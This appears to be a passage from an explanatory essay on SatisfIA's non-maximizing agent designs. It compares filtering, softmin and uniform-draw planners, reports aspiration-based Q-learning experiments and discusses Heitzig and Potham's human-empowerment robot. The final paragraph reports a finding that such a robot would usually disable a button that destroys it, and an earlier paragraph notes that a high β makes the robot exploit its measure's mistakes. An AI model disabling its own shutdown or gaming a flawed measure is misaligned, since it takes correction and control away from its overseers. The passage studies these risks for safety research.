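At $\rho = 1$, $L$ is the ordinary weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls toward minus infinity, $L$ approaches the largest of the separate losses, so a good result on one criterion no longer offsets a bad result on another.

The planner can instead filter its actions, keeping only those whose loss on one criterion is in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and worst available. It then filters the remaining actions by another criterion, and so on, and uses softmin on the last one. In the case of the terrible action, a filter removes everything with a loss above 100, so the planner never takes that action and can distinguish properly among the other 99 in the final draw.

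The order of the filters matters, though. Suppose three actions have the following losses.

| Action | Irreversible change | Power gained by the agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A planner that filters by irreversible change keeps only A, which gains the agent the most power. One that filters by power keeps only C, which does the most irreversible damage. Softmin on the sum of the two losses at $\eta = 2$ chooses A with probability 67%, B with 24% and C with 9%. Only a planner that minimized the larger loss would reliably choose the compromise, B.

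Filtering therefore seems better for excluding a danger that designers can measure well and would never accept in exchange for anything else. A combined loss is better when every criterion is rough and the available actions differ only moderately. The filter's cutoff depends on which actions are available, so some will pass even if all of them are dangerous. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it might leave the planner with no action to take.

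### Does the draw itself add safety?

The members of SatisfIA disagree about how much randomness contributes to safety. Many share the intuition behind quantilizers that randomizing tends to make an agent safer, so they oppose criteria that remove randomness. Heitzig, who worries that unsafe plans may be common, firmly prefers explicit safety criteria to plain randomization.

The disagreement depends largely on how often the criteria are wrong. Suppose 100 actions can meet the target and one of them is dangerous. The safety criterion gives the other 99 the same loss. It gives the dangerous action the highest loss if it is right and the lowest if it is wrong.

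| How the planner chooses | Chance of the dangerous action if the criterion is right | Chance if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly minimize the loss | 0% | 100% |
| Softmin at $\eta = 2$ | 0.14% | 6.9% |
| Uniform draw | 1% | 1% |

Strict minimization is safest if the criterion fails in this way less than about 0.15% of the time, a uniform draw is safest above about 13%, and softmin is safest in between. The width of that middle range supports using softmin, but nobody has measured how often such criteria fail.

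Heitzig's case gets stronger as more of the actions are dangerous. If 50 of the 100 actions were dangerous and the criterion correctly identified all of them, a uniform draw would pick a dangerous action half the time and softmin 12% of the time, while strict minimization would never pick one. The risk also accumulates over repeated draws. Even with only one dangerous action and a correct criterion, softmin would have about a 74% chance of choosing it at least once in 1,000 draws.

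### Hitting targets in practice

Experiments so far mostly test whether agents hit their targets. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an account of a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, describes attempts to train agents by trial and error to reach a given average reward. The agents succeeded when they only had to choose repeatedly among a few options with noisy rewards. In more complex settings, including a simple boat race and an empty grid, the results were poor or unstable.

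Learning to hit a target turned out to be harder than learning to maximize. A maximizer only has to learn which action is best, while an agent with a target needs accurate estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Early in training, some agents underestimated these values, so they chose maximizing actions and overshot. They later corrected the average by avoiding reward toward the end of each episode. An agent that hits its target this way still behaves like a maximizer part of the time, like the apple picker that harvests six apples on each of its opening days.

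Heitzig then turned to planning with a world model that designers supply. Dima and colleagues tested their planner on random decision trees, but they measured how much more computation it needs as the number of totals grows, not how safely it behaves. SatisfIA also planned simulations in small grid worlds designed to reveal safety problems. The project's index of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, lists posts on theory and an outlook on complexity, but none on such tests.

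Heitzig's more recent work still chooses actions at random but no longer uses a target. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. This is an explicit safety criterion of the kind Heitzig prefers, but it departs from SatisfIA's early rule against maximizing any function of the state of the world. The robot chooses actions with probability proportional to $\text{loss}^{-\beta}$, where the loss is lower when people have more power over the long run. At $\beta = 5$, halving an action's loss makes it 32 times as likely relative to the other actions.

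In a small grid, a locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. A robot can therefore learn helpful behavior while choosing somewhat randomly, but the test doesn't show that the randomness made the robot safer, because every run ended with the same $\beta$ and the test didn't include a flaw in the measure of power.

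In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop the theory further and leave testing to a companion paper. They keep $\beta$ finite because the world model may be wrong and because their measure of power will "almost certainly miss" some aspects of it. A low $\beta$ makes the robot more likely to take actions that the measure correctly scores as harmful, while a high $\beta$ makes it more likely to exploit the measure's mistakes. They don't give a rule for choosing between these risks.

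One of Heitzig and Potham's results shows that a soft choice may help little. Under most of the conditions they consider, the robot will disable a button that would destroy it if it can, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It will usually leave a pause button working. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether disabling the destroy button is undesirable, but a designer who thought it was couldn't rely on the random draw to prevent it. At $\beta = 5$, if disabling the button improved the measure by one bit, the robot would be 32 times as likely to disable it as to leave it alone.
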